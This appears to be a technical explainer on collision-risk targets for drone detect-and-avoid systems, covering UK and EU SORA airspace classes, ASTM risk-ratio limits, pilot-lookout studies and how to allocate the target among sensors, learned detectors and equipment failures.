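The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) adapted UK SORA from JARUS SORA 2.5. Its *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, in the text adopted by Decision No. 46, contains no target figures of its own and refers to those in the JARUS main body. Under this text, an application that follows UK SORA "shall be assumed to meet" the JARUS target. The CAA is working with JARUS to update the accident data and check the assumptions behind the figures, and it plans to publish targets of its own.

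The UK does change how airspace maps to risk classes. The EU's classes depend mainly on how much traffic is likely, whereas the UK's depend more on the type of traffic and whether its position is known. The table compares initial classes, and every row except the last covers flights away from airports and published instrument-flight routes.

| Flight | EU class | UK class |
|---|---|---|
| Below 500 ft, uncontrolled airspace, countryside | ARC-b | ARC-c |
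| Below 500 ft, uncontrolled airspace, town | ARC-c | ARC-c |
| Below 500 ft, Class D controlled airspace | ARC-c | ARC-b |
| Above 500 ft, Class D controlled airspace | ARC-d | ARC-c |
| Above 500 ft, Class A airspace, used mainly by airliners | ARC-d | ARC-d |

In uncontrolled airspace, the CAA gives no credit for flying low, because aircraft there may carry no transmitter, be out of radio contact and descend below 500 ft without warning. In Class D airspace, controllers know about the crewed aircraft and can ask their pilots to report before descending below 500 ft. The same delivery flight over farmland therefore needs medium performance in the UK and low performance in the EU. On the EU's scale, medium performance corresponds to an RR of 0.33 and low performance to an RR of 0.66.

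Under the UK CAA's *Annex C*, the residual class sets the performance requirement, as it does in the EU. The CAA scheduled an amendment to the main text for 1 October 2026. Unmanned Airspace reports that the CAA's Decision 60 refines that text and strengthens Annexes A, B and E.

### ASTM's fixed limits

ASTM's F3442-23, the 2023 standard for small drones, sets limits that depend only on whether the intruder transmits its position by ADS-B, not on where the drone flies.

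| Intruder | Highest RR | Highest LR |
|---|---|---|
| Transmits ADS-B | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Does not transmit ADS-B | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The standard sets separate limits on equipment failures. The looser limits for aircraft that don't broadcast their position presumably reflect how hard they are to detect, since a collision with one is no less serious.

A drone that only just meets both limits must also make each loss of well clear less likely to become an NMAC, so it has to keep increasing its distance from the other aircraft after losing well clear. The RR limit divided by the LR limit is 0.45 for transmitting aircraft and 0.60 for the others. If 10% of losses of well clear become NMACs without a system, then with a system exactly at the LR limit, at most 4.5% may do so for transmitting aircraft and 6% for the others.

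The overall risk ratio depends on the mix of traffic. Zipline's figure for small private aircraft is that 30% do not transmit. If the same share applies to all traffic, and transmitting and silent aircraft are equally likely to cause an NMAC, a drone that only just meets ASTM's limits has an overall RR of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.30, or about 0.22. The drone would narrowly fail the 0.2 required in the first worked example. It would satisfy SORA's 0.33 for ARC-c but not the 0.1 for ARC-d.

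Underhill and colleagues converted the limit of 0.30, which was already in the 2020 edition, into a likelihood of collision. They multiplied it by the estimated 0.0006 to 0.001 collisions per NMAC between a drone and a crewed aircraft. This means that 0.018% to 0.03% of encounters that would be NMACs without detect-and-avoid end in a collision, which they judge to be at least as safe as encounters between two crewed aircraft whose pilots rely on sight. The likelihood is low mainly because the drone is small. Even without detect-and-avoid, it would be at most 0.1%.

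### Where the limits came from

ASTM's limits appear to come from the work of ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft, and at least one of them has a precedent in crewed aviation. According to *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022), ICAO requires systems equivalent to TCAS to achieve a risk ratio of 0.18 against aircraft without such a system and 0.04 against aircraft that have one. The 0.18 figure is the same as ASTM's limit for cooperative aircraft, and the situations are similar because a light aeroplane that transmits ADS-B can be detected but does not coordinate its manoeuvres with the drone. The match suggests a common origin but doesn't prove one, and neither TCAS figure explains the 0.30 or the two LR limits.

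If 0.18 did come from TCAS, it originally described what a system could achieve for airliners with trained crews, when intruders had working transponders. It would not have been based on the traffic that small drones meet or on a tolerated number of collisions. The limit is still demanding. A system tested in the same 2022 paper, which avoids collisions only by telling pilots to change speed, met neither ICAO's limits nor ASTM's.

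It is unclear from ASTM's public summary whether the 2025 edition keeps the four numbers. Its safety targets refer to the collision proxy instead of the NMAC, so the same numbers would set a different requirement. A developer who met 0.30 under the 2023 edition needs to recalculate the ratio before claiming it under the 2025 edition.

### An absolute rate or a relative reduction

An absolute target limits the harm people care about, such as a crop duster pilot's chance of being hit. A drone that removes 80% of a large risk can be more dangerous than one that removes none of a tiny risk. An absolute target also gives the operator credit for everything that reduces collisions, including flying at night or on routes with little traffic. Its weakness is that it requires an estimate of traffic, which is least reliable at low altitude, where many aircraft do not transmit. The estimate can also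 go out of date when a flying club opens or a farm hires a crop duster.

A relative target avoids that problem because encounters per hour appear in both the numerator and denominator of the risk ratio and cancel out. A developer can therefore test a system in simulation without knowing exactly how busy the airspace is. One limit can apply to every customer, and a regulator can compare products on the same set of encounters. Katz and colleagues describe the risk ratio as an internationally accepted measure of safety. They list the rate of unnecessary alerts as a separate measure, which matters because a system could lower its risk ratio by manoeuvring at the slightest sign of traffic.

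Comparing risk ratios shows which of two designs removes more risk, but judging whether either removes enough also requires a tolerable collision rate. RTCA's DO-365, the standard for larger drones, records the concern that the committee had no top-level safety requirement to work from.

The RR can also rise when an operator makes flights safer. Suppose a fleet would have 100 unmitigated NMACs, 80 with aircraft that transmit and 20 with aircraft that don't. The system fails to prevent 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, which leaves 8 + 12 = 20 NMACs and an RR of 20/100 = 0.2. The operator then plans routes before take-off that avoid all the transmitting aircraft. Only the 20 unmitigated NMACs with non-transmitting aircraft remain, and the system still fails to prevent 12 of them, so the RR is now 12/20 = 0.6. The operation has fewer NMACs than before, but a regulator who looked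 only at the RR would conclude that it had become three times worse.

A regulator learns little from the risk ratio where encounters are very rare. Suppose a drone over remote forest would have one collision per billion flight hours with no system, a hundredth of SORA's target for uncontrolled airspace. An RR of 0.9 and an RR of 0.1 would both keep it far below the target, and they differ by less than one collision per billion hours. Other hazards of the system may matter more. If false detections make the drone dive towards the trees, they could add more risk than the system removes, and the risk ratio would not include that added risk. The ratio is also hard to estimate from flight records when encounters are so rare. If there were two NMACs in flights without the system and one in a similar number of flights with it, the RR would be 0.5, but one more NMAC with the system would make it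 1. If there were no NMACs without the system, the ratio would be undefined.

A developer can use both kinds of target by solving the equation for traffic instead of the risk ratio:

highest tolerable unmitigated NMAC rate = target ÷ (RR × P(collision | NMAC))

A drone that only just meets ASTM's limits, with an overall RR of about 0.22, can meet a target of 10⁻⁷ if there are at most about 4.6 unmitigated NMACs per million flight hours, assuming one collision in ten NMACs. The developer can demonstrate the risk ratio once for a stated mix of encounters, and each operator can then check whether local traffic stays below that rate. If the share of aircraft that don't transmit exceeds 30%, the overall RR rises and the tolerable rate falls, so the operator has to know the mix of traffic as well as its density.

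## Comparing the target with human pilots

A detect-and-avoid system takes over a pilot's lookout, so human pilots' performance is an obvious benchmark. ASTM intends its standard for small drones to achieve the safety purpose of the "see and avoid" rule. Judging whether a risk ratio (RR) of 0.30 achieves that purpose requires measuring how often pilots see other aircraft and whether they see them early enough to turn away.

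### What pilots saw in the ASSURE flight tests

ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024, updated October 2025), the final report of project A65 for the FAA, describes flights by 78 pilots from a university flight school in Mississippi. The pilots were 22 years old on average, and half had no more than 180 hours in single-engine aircraft.

Each pilot flew a set route by day, usually in a Cessna 172, with a safety pilot in the right-hand seat. The pilots did not know that the researchers were testing their lookout. Each pilot wore eye-tracking glasses and called out any traffic they saw, and a researcher on board recorded the time of each call. An intruder aircraft flew a route timed to meet them, usually 500 ft lower.

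| Intruder and approach | Times seen | Average distance when seen |
|---|---|---|
| Light aeroplane, overtaken | 55 of 60 | 8,200 ft (2.5 km) |
| Helicopter, overtaken | 15 of 33 | 4,700 ft (1.4 km) |
| Helicopter, head-on | 6 of 24 | 2,700 ft (0.8 km) |
| Helicopter, crossing from the left | 8 of 11 | 4,400 ft (1.4 km) |
| Helicopter, crossing from the right | 4 of 11 | 6,200 ft (1.9 km) |
| Drone with an 18 ft wingspan, overtaken | 22 of 50 | 2,100 ft (0.6 km) |

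Pilots saw the intruder in 110 of 189 encounters, or 58%. They did best when slowly overtaking another aeroplane, which gave them a long time to look, and worst head-on, where they missed the helicopter three times out of four. When they did see it, the average sighting distance gave them about 15 seconds before the aircraft would meet, at the average closing speed of 110 knots.

The tests may have made the pilots look better at spotting traffic than they normally are. More than half said they had watched for traffic more than usual, although they were no more likely to see it than the other pilots. Some who met the helicopter several times in one flight tried to predict where it would appear next. But the eye-tracking data suggest that pilots with few flight hours scan a narrower part of the view, so more experienced pilots might have seen more.

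### How the chance of a sighting builds up

These counts apply only to the aircraft and speeds that ASSURE tested. To extend them to other encounters, researchers use a visual acquisition model that J. W. Andrews developed at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Underhill and colleagues updated. It gives the rate at which a pilot who has not yet seen an intruder will see it:

chance of sighting per second = β × (A ÷ r²) × e^(−2.996 × r ÷ R)

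- A is the area that the intruder presents to the pilot and r is its distance, so A ÷ r² is its apparent size.
- R is the visibility. The exponential term represents the loss of contrast in haze, and only 5% of the contrast remains when the intruder is at distance R.
- β is search effectiveness, which covers everything about the pilot's lookout. Researchers can find it only by fitting the model to flight tests.

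If S is the sum of these rates over every second so far, the probability that the pilot has seen the intruder is 1 − e^(−S).

*Unalerted Air-to-Air Visual Acquisition* (Andrews, 1991) estimated β at 17,000 from 64 encounters in which 24 pilots, who thought they were in a workload study, saw the intruder 36 times. ASSURE estimated β at 2,859 from 431 encounters with crewed aircraft in A65 and an earlier project.

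Suppose two Cessna 172s are closing head-on at 300 ft per second (about 180 knots) in visibility of 60,000 ft (18 km). Each has a frontal area of 110 square feet. At 6,000 ft, its apparent size is 110 ÷ 6,000², or about 3 millionths, and haze leaves 74% of the contrast. With Andrews's β, the chance of a sighting in that second is 17,000 × 0.00000306 × 0.74, or 3.8%. Adding up the rates from two minutes before the collision until the aeroplanes are 6,000 ft apart gives S = 0.48, so the probability that the pilot has seen the other aeroplane by then is 1 − e^(−0.48), or 38%.

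| Time to collision | Distance | Seen by then, β = 17,000 | Seen by then, β = 2,859 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 12,000 ft | 13% | 2% |
| 20 s | 6,000 ft | 38% | 8% |
| 12 s | 3,600 ft | 64% | 16% |

Most sightings come late, because halving the distance makes the intruder look four times as large. ASSURE's standard assumption is that a pilot takes 12 seconds to start turning after a sighting, so a pilot who first sees the intruder in the last row has no time left to turn. When haze cuts visibility to 3 miles, the legal minimum for many visual flights, the 38% falls to 12%.

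Differences between the two studies, rather than a decline in how well pilots look out, may explain the sixfold gap between their values of β. Andrews counted only the time when the intruder was roughly ahead, between the pilot's 10 o'clock and 2 o'clock. ASSURE used a much wider field of view, which probably lowers the average because it includes directions where pilots seldom look. Andrews's volunteers were also far more experienced, averaging more than 900 hours in simple single-engine aeroplanes alone.

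### From sightings to risk ratios

Seeing another aircraft prevents a near mid-air collision (NMAC) only if the pilot manoeuvres in time, so both research teams added avoidance to the model and simulated whole encounters.

Underhill and colleagues simulated encounters in which both pilots could look out for each other and manoeuvre. They used values of β from 4,250 to 17,000, and each aircraft began to turn 10 seconds after its pilot saw the other. At the minimum visibility for visual flight, the RR ranged from 0.004 to 0.24. The simulated pilots were better than real ones, because their manoeuvres were guided by software that was given the exact position and velocity of the other aircraft. The team accepted this bias because it makes the human benchmark harder for a drone to match.

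Even ASTM's limit of 0.30 for aircraft that don't broadcast their position is worse than the top of that range. The team still judged it safe enough by comparing collisions instead of NMACs. They estimated that two crewed aircraft collide in 0.01% to 0.6% of encounters that would otherwise be NMACs. A drone at ASTM's limit would collide in 0.018% to 0.03% of them, which is towards the safer end of the range for crewed aircraft.

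ASSURE used its own β of 2,859 and varied how quickly and sharply the pilots turned. The table gives the RR and the loss-of-well-clear ratio (LR) for two Cessna 172s. A standard-rate turn completes a full circle in two minutes.

| Turn rate and delay after sighting | RR, one pilot avoids | RR, both avoid | LR, one pilot avoids | LR, both avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 s | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.817 | 0.650 |
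| Standard, 6 s | 0.678 | 0.444 | 0.800 | 0.617 |
| Three times standard, 6 s | 0.619 | 0.297 | 0.729 | 0.481 |
| Three times standard, 3 s | 0.503 | 0.247 | 0.631 | 0.396 |

ASSURE concludes that these results support ASTM's limits of 0.30 for the RR and 0.50 for the LR. It cites the third row and a similar result (0.309 and 0.529) for pilots with a β of 4,081 who make a standard turn after 6 seconds. Both examples deliberately favour the human pilots to make the benchmark conservative, but the match with ASTM's limits depends on that choice. ASSURE simulated 16 combinations of turn rate and delay at its recommended β, and two pilots met both limits in only three of them. With a standard turn and a 12-second delay, they had almost twice as many NMACs as ASTM would allow a drone.

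The ratios are also less precise than their three decimal places imply. ASSURE describes a set of 10,000 encounters, but every RR in its results is a multiple of 1/320. This suggests that the RRs came from its smaller set, in which 32 encounters led to NMACs without avoidance and the team ran each of those 32 ten times. If so, the difference between 0.297 and 0.309 is four NMACs in 320 simulated runs.

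### Whether a drone must match one pilot or two

One view is that a drone need only do as well as the pilot it replaces. US rules require each pilot to keep watch and give way, but they don't set a level of safety that two pilots must reach together. A drone with an RR of about 0.78 would match an ordinary pilot in ASSURE's simulation. On this view, even the quickest and sharpest response to a sighting would justify a limit no stricter than 0.50, and a limit of 0.30 would hold drones to a standard that no single pilot in the simulation met. ASSURE also cautions against setting a standard too restrictive to be feasible.

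ASSURE nevertheless argues for the combined performance of two pilots, because the pilot of a crewed aircraft usually cannot see a small drone. In its standard case, if 100 encounters between two light aeroplanes would all end in NMACs with nobody looking out, 58 still do when both pilots look out. If a drone replaces one aeroplane and avoids exactly as well as its pilot did, but the other pilot cannot see it, about 78 NMACs remain, so that pilot is in more danger than before. To bring the number back to 58, the drone would have to achieve an RR of 0.58 on its own.

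As a rule of thumb, the RR for two pilots is the square of the RR for one, because an NMAC happens only if both pilots fail to prevent it. Squaring 0.775 gives 0.60, close to the simulated 0.584. The EU's limit of 0.66 for its lower-risk airspace falls between the one-pilot and two-pilot figures, so it would satisfy the first view but not the second.

The amount of protection lost depends on the drone's size. ASSURE's pilots saw the 18 ft drone in 44% of encounters, but half of those sightings came within about 1,800 ft. Most delivery drones are much smaller. Underhill and colleagues assume in their model that the eye cannot make out anything smaller than one minute of arc, a sixtieth of a degree. Under that assumption, a pilot cannot see a roughly round drone with a visible area of one square foot until it is about 3,900 ft away. At the closing speed in the worked example, that leaves 13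 seconds, one more than the pilot needs to begin a turn.

A drone's small size makes it harder to see but also less likely to be hit, which complicates the case for a two-pilot standard. With an RR of 0.584 and 0.025 collisions per NMAC, about 1.5% of the encounters that would have been NMACs between two crewed aircraft end in a collision. A small drone collides in a smaller share of such encounters even with no detect-and-avoid system. The case for a strict limit therefore depends more on the duty to give way than on the chance of a collision, and the proposed US rule would change who must give way.

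### ASTM's review of the limits

In July 2025, ASTM began revising its standard under work item WK95693, which may change the limits. The first task is to review Underhill and colleagues' paper, five ASSURE projects and other research from industry. The projects include A23, its successor A65, and A68. CANSO's *Unifly Concludes Contribution to FAA ASSURE A68 Project on Detect-and-Avoid Well-Clear Requirements* (2026) reports that A68 tested well-clear requirements for small drones in simulations and flight tests. ASTM will update the performance requirements only "if considered necessary", and the work item includes no proposed figures.

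The research could support either a stricter or a looser RR limit. Underhill and colleagues' two-pilot range of 0.004 to 0.24 would support a stricter one if ASTM applied it directly to drones, while ASSURE's standard two-pilot case, 0.584, would support a looser one. Because both figures use the two-pilot benchmark, choosing between one pilot and two would not be enough to set the limit. The committee would also have to decide which β represents a typical pilot, and how quickly and sharply that pilot turns. Underhill and colleagues expect that more realistic modelling of pilots could lead ASTM to relax its limits. Both teams also calculated risk ratios for NMACs, not for the collision proxy in the 2025 edition, so someone would have to rerun the simulations before using them to set its limit.

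Human performance is no guide for some of the flights that the ASTM standard covers. The standard applies at night and in cloud as well as in clear daylight, but the pilots in these tests flew by day in good visibility. A pilot in cloud cannot see other aircraft to avoid them, so a drone could match human performance there without avoiding any.

A separate ASTM project may rely less on the comparison with pilots. *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements* proposes risk criteria for categories of operation, such as low, medium and high risk, and these criteria may differ from the present risk ratios. The categories would be based on an assessment of the air risk, so a drone's required performance could depend on where it flies.

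## Dividing the target among sensing, learned functions and equipment failures

A risk ratio (RR) limit of 0.30 applies to a whole detect-and-avoid system. The maker of a camera and its neural network cannot test those parts by themselves against the limit, because the risk ratio also depends on the drone's speed, its climb rate and the avoidance software. Under ASTM's 2023 standard, the system integrator, the company that assembles the parts and shows that the whole system meets the ratios, is responsible for dividing the limit.

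### From one ratio to a requirement for each part

A drone prevents a near mid-air collision (NMAC) only if the intruder is within its sensors' view, the detector finds it in time and the manoeuvre works. As an approximation:

RR = 1 − (share of intruders in view × share of those detected in time × share of those avoided) + induced NMACs per original NMAC

Suppose 95% of intruders approach from directions that the sensors cover, the manoeuvre works 90% of the time if it starts on time, and the drone's manoeuvres cause two new NMACs for every 100 original ones. To reach an RR of 0.30, the system must prevent 72% of the original NMACs, so the detector must find at least 0.72 ÷ (0.95 × 0.90), or 84%, of the intruders in view. If the manoeuvre works only 80% of the time, the detector must find 95%.

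The drone's room to manoeuvre can matter as much as its detector. When Callari and colleagues repeated their simulation with the same detector and avoidance rule but cut the vertical room from 30 m to 15 m, the RR rose from 3.5% to 12.7%.

ASTM therefore sets no detection range, field of view or track accuracy. The integrator must choose these values and show that they are sufficient to meet the required RR and loss-of-well-clear ratio (LR). Some developers start from fixed figures instead. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) requires detection of cooperative traffic at 20 nautical miles (37 km), up to 110° either side of the flight path and 15° above and below it, at least once a second. A supplier can test against those figures directly, but meeting them does not establish what RR the finished system will achieve.

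### The time budget at one closing speed

"In time" has to be expressed as a distance. *Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* (2023), a paper from Canada's National Research Council in the journal *Drones*, sets out four distances: at first detection, at classification as a threat, at the warning to the pilot, and at the start of the manoeuvre. Each must be at least as large as the next, and the last equals the closing speed times the time the manoeuvre takes.

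In the earlier example, an aeroplane and a drone close head-on at 80 m/s. If both fly at the same height, the drone avoids an NMAC by climbing 100 ft (30 m) at 6 m/s, and it must finish the climb before the aeroplane is within 500 ft (150 m).

| Step | Time taken | Distance left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First detection | – | 800 m |
| Tracker settles on a velocity | 2 s | 640 m |
| Software raises the alert and commands the climb | 0.5 s | 600 m |
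| Drone climbs 30 m | 5 s | 200 m |

The drone finishes with 50 m to spare, or about 0.6 seconds, so the detector must first detect the aeroplane at least 750 m away. Each extra second of delay adds 80 m to that distance. If a remote pilot had to approve the climb, the 8 seconds that Chen and colleagues allowed for reacting and entering a command would add 640 m. A faster aeroplane that closes at 110 m/s would raise the requirement from 750 m to 975 m, even without pilot approval.

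Meeting the LR limit requires a much longer detection range than meeting the RR limit. To stay outside ASTM's well-clear boundary, the same drone must climb 250 ft (76 m) before the aeroplane is within 2,000 ft (610 m). The climb takes 12.7 seconds, so the drone must detect the aeroplane when it is about 1.8 km away. A detector with a range of only 800 m could still help to meet the LR limit in slower or less direct encounters, but not in this one.

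### Track accuracy and false alarms

Detecting the aeroplane early helps only if the drone can predict where it will pass. Edwards and Mackay (2018), in *Determining Required Surveillance Performance for Unmanned Aircraft Sense and Avoid*, derived a formula for sensors that measure direction from the drone, such as cameras and airborne radar:

error in predicted miss distance = error in angle rate × (time to closest approach)² × closing speed

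The angle rate is how fast the intruder's direction changes, in radians per second. Suppose the tracker's typical error in this rate is 0.1° per second. In the example above, the drone starts its climb 7.5 seconds before closest approach, when the error in the predicted miss distance is about 8 m. To stay well clear, it would have to start about 20 seconds before, when the error is about 58 m, which is most of the 76 m separation it is trying to achieve. A tracker can therefore be accurate enough to avoid an NMAC but not to stay well clear. If the error exceeds the separation that the drone can gain, the drone may climb into an aeroplane that would have missed it.

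Tracking for longer reduces the error but uses up time. By Edwards and Mackay's filter formula, a camera that measures direction to within 0.1° ten times a second has an angle-rate error of 0.11° per second after one second and 0.04° per second after two. The range shrinks by 80 m during the extra second. The formula assumes that the errors in successive measurements are independent. If only five of the 20 measurements in two seconds are effectively independent, the error is about twice as large.

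The detector also needs a limit on false alarms. As a rule of thumb, ASTM suggests keeping them below 10% of the tracks encountered. If a drone tracks one real aircraft in 100 flight hours, that allows roughly one false alarm in 1,000 hours, or in 36 million frames from a camera running at ten frames a second. Only false alarms that lead to a hazardous manoeuvre count in the RR, so the integrator has to limit the others separately.

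Cautious settings cause some unnecessary manoeuvres even when the detector has correctly found an aircraft. In Edwards and Mackay's model, a drone that manoeuvres whenever it predicts a vertical miss of less than 300 ft does so three times for every encounter that would have come within 100 ft. Lowering the threshold means fewer manoeuvres but leaves less margin for prediction errors.

### Calculating the risk ratio from probability of detection

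The Canadian paper combines range and field of view in one calculation. For each intruder speed and direction of approach, it calculates the distance at which the drone must begin to turn. If the intruder is within the sensor's range and field of view at that distance, the encounter counts as resolved. The RR for each speed is the share of encounters left unresolved, and the overall RR is an average weighted by how common each speed is.

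The paper's example is a drone flying at 60 knots with a 60° field of view and a range of 1 km. Its RR is 0.15 against intruders at 40 knots, which it meets only from ahead, but 0.83 against intruders at 120 knots, which can approach from any direction. Over the assumed mix of speeds, the RR is 0.82. It falls to 0.69 if the intruder's pilot is assumed to see and avoid the drone whenever the two aircraft close at less than 56 knots. Under the same assumption, widening the field of view to 120° and doubling the range lowers the RR to 0.52. Beyond about 1 km, extra range hardly helps, because the remaining NMACs involve aircraft outside the field of view. The drone would need a field of view of at least 300° to reach an RR of 0.1.

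These figures treat detection as certain inside the sensor's limits. The paper then replaces that yes-or-no test with a probability of detection, which falls with distance:

RR for one intruder speed = 1 − average, over all directions, of P(detection at the distance where the manoeuvre must begin)

The probability of detection is zero outside the field of view. Suppose a drone's cameras cover 240° and detect 90% of intruders within that field at the required distance. If intruders are equally likely from every direction, the RR is 1 − (240 ÷ 360 × 0.9), or 0.40. A perfect detector would lower the RR only to 0.33, so this drone can't meet a limit of 0.30 without more cameras.

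The method is simple enough for an operator to use, but it covers only level flight and horizontal turns. It also gives every direction equal weight. Edwards and Mackay give more weight to aircraft pairs that close quickly, because such pairs meet more often. Head-on encounters therefore count for more.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, used simulation to find which combinations of detector properties were acceptable, rather than the RR of one design. They described a detector by its field of view and a probability of detection that varies linearly with distance. They simulated 10,000 encounters for each of 3,528 combinations and accepted those in which fewer than 30% of encounters ended in an NMAC. They also developed a faster method that uses results from similar combinations and accepts a combination only with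 95% confidence. A detector's maker can use these results to trade field of view against detection at long range.

### Why accuracy per image does not give the risk ratio

Makers of detectors usually measure accuracy image by image. In *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) compared that measure with the outcomes of whole encounters. On 7,200 simulated test images, their detector found 91% of the aircraft, and 99.7% of its detections were correct. They then connected it to avoidance software and ran 8,640 encounters that would all have been NMACs without avoidance.

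Conditions with better image scores generally had fewer NMACs, but the correlation was loose. The detector scored best on images of a Boeing 737, yet the NMAC rate for the 737 fell between the rates for the two smaller aircraft. The 99.7% is also weak evidence about false alarms in service, because every test image contained an aircraft, while a drone's camera mostly records empty sky.

One reason for the mismatch is that an image score weights all moments equally, even though some matter much more to collision risk. About 62% of the test images showed an aircraft within 500 m, which leaves less than six seconds at the closing speeds in the simulated encounters. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) calculates how much each miss adds to the risk of collision. A miss adds the most risk when the drone has just enough time left to avoid the intruder, and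 adds no risk in the last moment, when the drone can no longer get out of the way. Training a detector on more images from the critical moments reduced NMACs by 33%. Adding a penalty for risky misses during training brought the reduction to 37%.

Only encounters on a collision course can count towards the RR, and these look different from ordinary traffic. The intruder appears as a few dim pixels that hardly move against the background (*A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course*, 2021). Misses in successive frames are therefore correlated. If the network misses the intruder against a patch of cloud, it will probably miss it again in the next frame, which shows almost the same pixels against the same cloud.

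Two detectors that each find the aircraft in 50% of images can miss very different numbers of intruders. One might find every aircraft in about half of its frames, at random, and so detect nearly every intruder within a second. Another might find half of all aircraft in every frame and miss the other half entirely.

In the time-budget example, suppose the aeroplane becomes large enough to detect at 950 m. The camera then has 2.5 seconds, or 25 frames, before the 750 m deadline. The table gives the chance that it misses the aeroplane in all 25.

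| Chance of detection in one frame | Independent misses | Misses that persist for 5 frames at a time | Fully correlated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 59% | 90% |
| 50% | 0.000003% | 3% | 50% |
| 90% | Practically zero | 0.001% | 10% |

A detector with a 50% chance of spotting an intruder in each frame can be almost perfect or too poor to meet a limit of 0.30, depending only on how correlated the frames are. A requirement that the maker can test should therefore be set per encounter, for example "detect at least 84% of intruders on a collision course by 750 m".

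The same problem can affect simulations. Corso and colleagues drew each miss separately when they calculated risk, although they tested the finished detectors on rendered images. Callari and colleagues replaced the camera with a model whose probability of detecting an intruder depends on distance. If that model draws each cycle's result independently, it will produce too few long runs of misses, and the simulated RR will be too low.

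### Logic and total risk ratio

So far, every part has worked as designed. The RR under that assumption is the logic risk ratio, which includes the detector's normal misses, gaps in its field of view and expected delays. The total risk ratio adds equipment failures such as a dead camera or a lost radio link. If a failed system gives no protection:

total RR = share of encounters with the system working × logic RR + share with the system failed × 1

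ASTM's limits of 0.18 and 0.30 are logic ratios. The standard limits failures separately, according to the risk of the airspace.

| Equipment | Airspace | Loss of function | Hazardously misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | Low air risk | Less than 1 in 100 flight hours | Less than 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Class 2 | Medium air risk | Less than 1 in 1,000 flight hours | Less than 1 in 10,000 flight hours |

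Hazardously misleading information comes from dangerous hardware or software faults that the system does not detect. ASTM sets a limit ten times stricter for it, following FAA guidance for small aeroplanes, which usually treats a malfunction without warning as one category more severe than a plain loss of function.

Suppose a Class 1 system fails once every 100 flight hours, and each time the drone flies on for half an hour before it lands. The system is then unavailable for 0.5% of the time. If its logic RR is 0.30, its total RR is 0.995 × 0.30 + 0.005, or about 0.304, so ordinary failures at the permitted rate raise the total RR only slightly.

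Hidden faults can matter more because they last longer. Suppose a fault that blinds the detector occurs once in 1,000 flight hours, and technicians find it only at inspections every 50 flight hours. The drone flies with the fault for 25 hours on average, so it is unprotected 2.5% of the time, and the total RR rises to about 0.32.

Sources disagree on whether SORA, the JARUS risk assessment, limits the total risk ratio (RR) or the logic RR, which applies when the system is working. ASTM states that JARUS specifies total risk ratios. *Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* interprets SORA's ratio as one for a working system, with separate requirements covering failures. The difference hardly matters for a system that is unavailable 0.5% of the time, unless its logic RR is already at the limit.

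### Where a learned detector's miss belongs

Now suppose the equipment never fails, but glare from a low sun blinds the camera in 10% of encounters. In the rest, the system achieves an RR of 0.25. The overall RR is 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.325, which exceeds the limit of 0.30.

A developer might argue that the blind periods are failures and belong under the failure limits, but the result depends on how the developer counts them. Suppose the glare lasts six minutes in each flight hour, and the drone meets an intruder on a collision course once in 2,000 flight hours.

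| How the developer counts the glare | Result | Does it meet the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| As normal performance | RR of 0.325 | No |
| As loss of function, once per blind period | 1 per flight hour | No, 100 times the Class 1 limit |
| As misleading information, once per missed intruder | 1 in 20,000 flight hours | Yes, in both classes |

The last option would let a developer exclude the conditions in which the detector performs worst from the RR and still pass. The limit on misleading information is a rate per flight hour, so even a poor detector can meet it in quiet airspace, where there are few aircraft to miss.

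Under ASTM's text, if glare makes a working detector miss an aircraft, the miss counts in the logic risk ratio (RR), not as misleading information. That RR includes the detector's specified performance, and misleading information covers only faults. The text also lists direct sunlight as a form of interference for cameras, and the detector must meet every performance requirement despite the interference found where it operates.

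The integrator can instead document low sun as a condition in which the system does not meet the requirements. The RR of 0.25 then applies only to flights without glare, and is fair only if the operator avoids flying in low sun. If flights continue as before, the drone's actual RR is still 0.325.

In *UAS Sense and Avoid Integrity and Continuity*, Jamoom, Canolla and colleagues instead use measures borrowed from satellite navigation. They count any missed or late alert as hazardously misleading information, whether or not a part has failed. False alerts count against continuity, the ability to finish a flight without interruption. This approach directly limits the probability of a dangerous miss, but they calculate that probability from known distributions of sensor error and intruder acceleration. A neural network's failures to recognise unusual aircraft do not follow any such distribution.

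It is better to count a learned detector's misses as normal performance than as failures, because redundancy, the usual remedy for failures, does not work on them. ASTM lets an integrator meet the loss-of-function limit with redundant equipment if the channels are isolated from each other. A second camera protects against the first one breaking, but two cameras that face the same sun and run the same network will tend to miss the same aircraft.

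Engineers can anticipate glare, but a network may fail to recognise a certain type of ultralight without anyone knowing. Those misses will appear in the logic RR only if the test encounters include that type.

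## Showing that the learned component was specified, trained and tested properly

Tests reveal only the weaknesses they cover, so an assessor also has to examine how the developer specified the network's task, collected its images, trained it and installed it on the drone. Aviation authorities examine conventional software in this way, but their usual method depends on a link between code and requirements that a trained network does not have.

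### Why DO-178C does not carry over to trained weights

DO-178C, RTCA's standard for airborne software, grades software by the harm a failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). At levels A to C, the developer must link each requirement to the code that meets it and the code back to the requirements, and run tests that exercise all of the code. If a requirement calls for an alert when the predicted miss distance is below 500 ft, an engineer can point to the line that makes the comparison and to the test that runs it. A line that serves no requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody intended.

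A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no single weight corresponds to "find a light aeroplane at 750 m". SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the joint committee that is writing a standard for machine learning, likewise says that people cannot directly understand a trained model's complex design and that its details do not trace to the functions the aircraft needs. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), by the same committee, examines why existing standards fall short.

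Test coverage doesn't help either. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions for every image, so processing one photograph can run nearly all of its code. A developer could therefore reach almost full coverage without testing whether the network recognises a helicopter.

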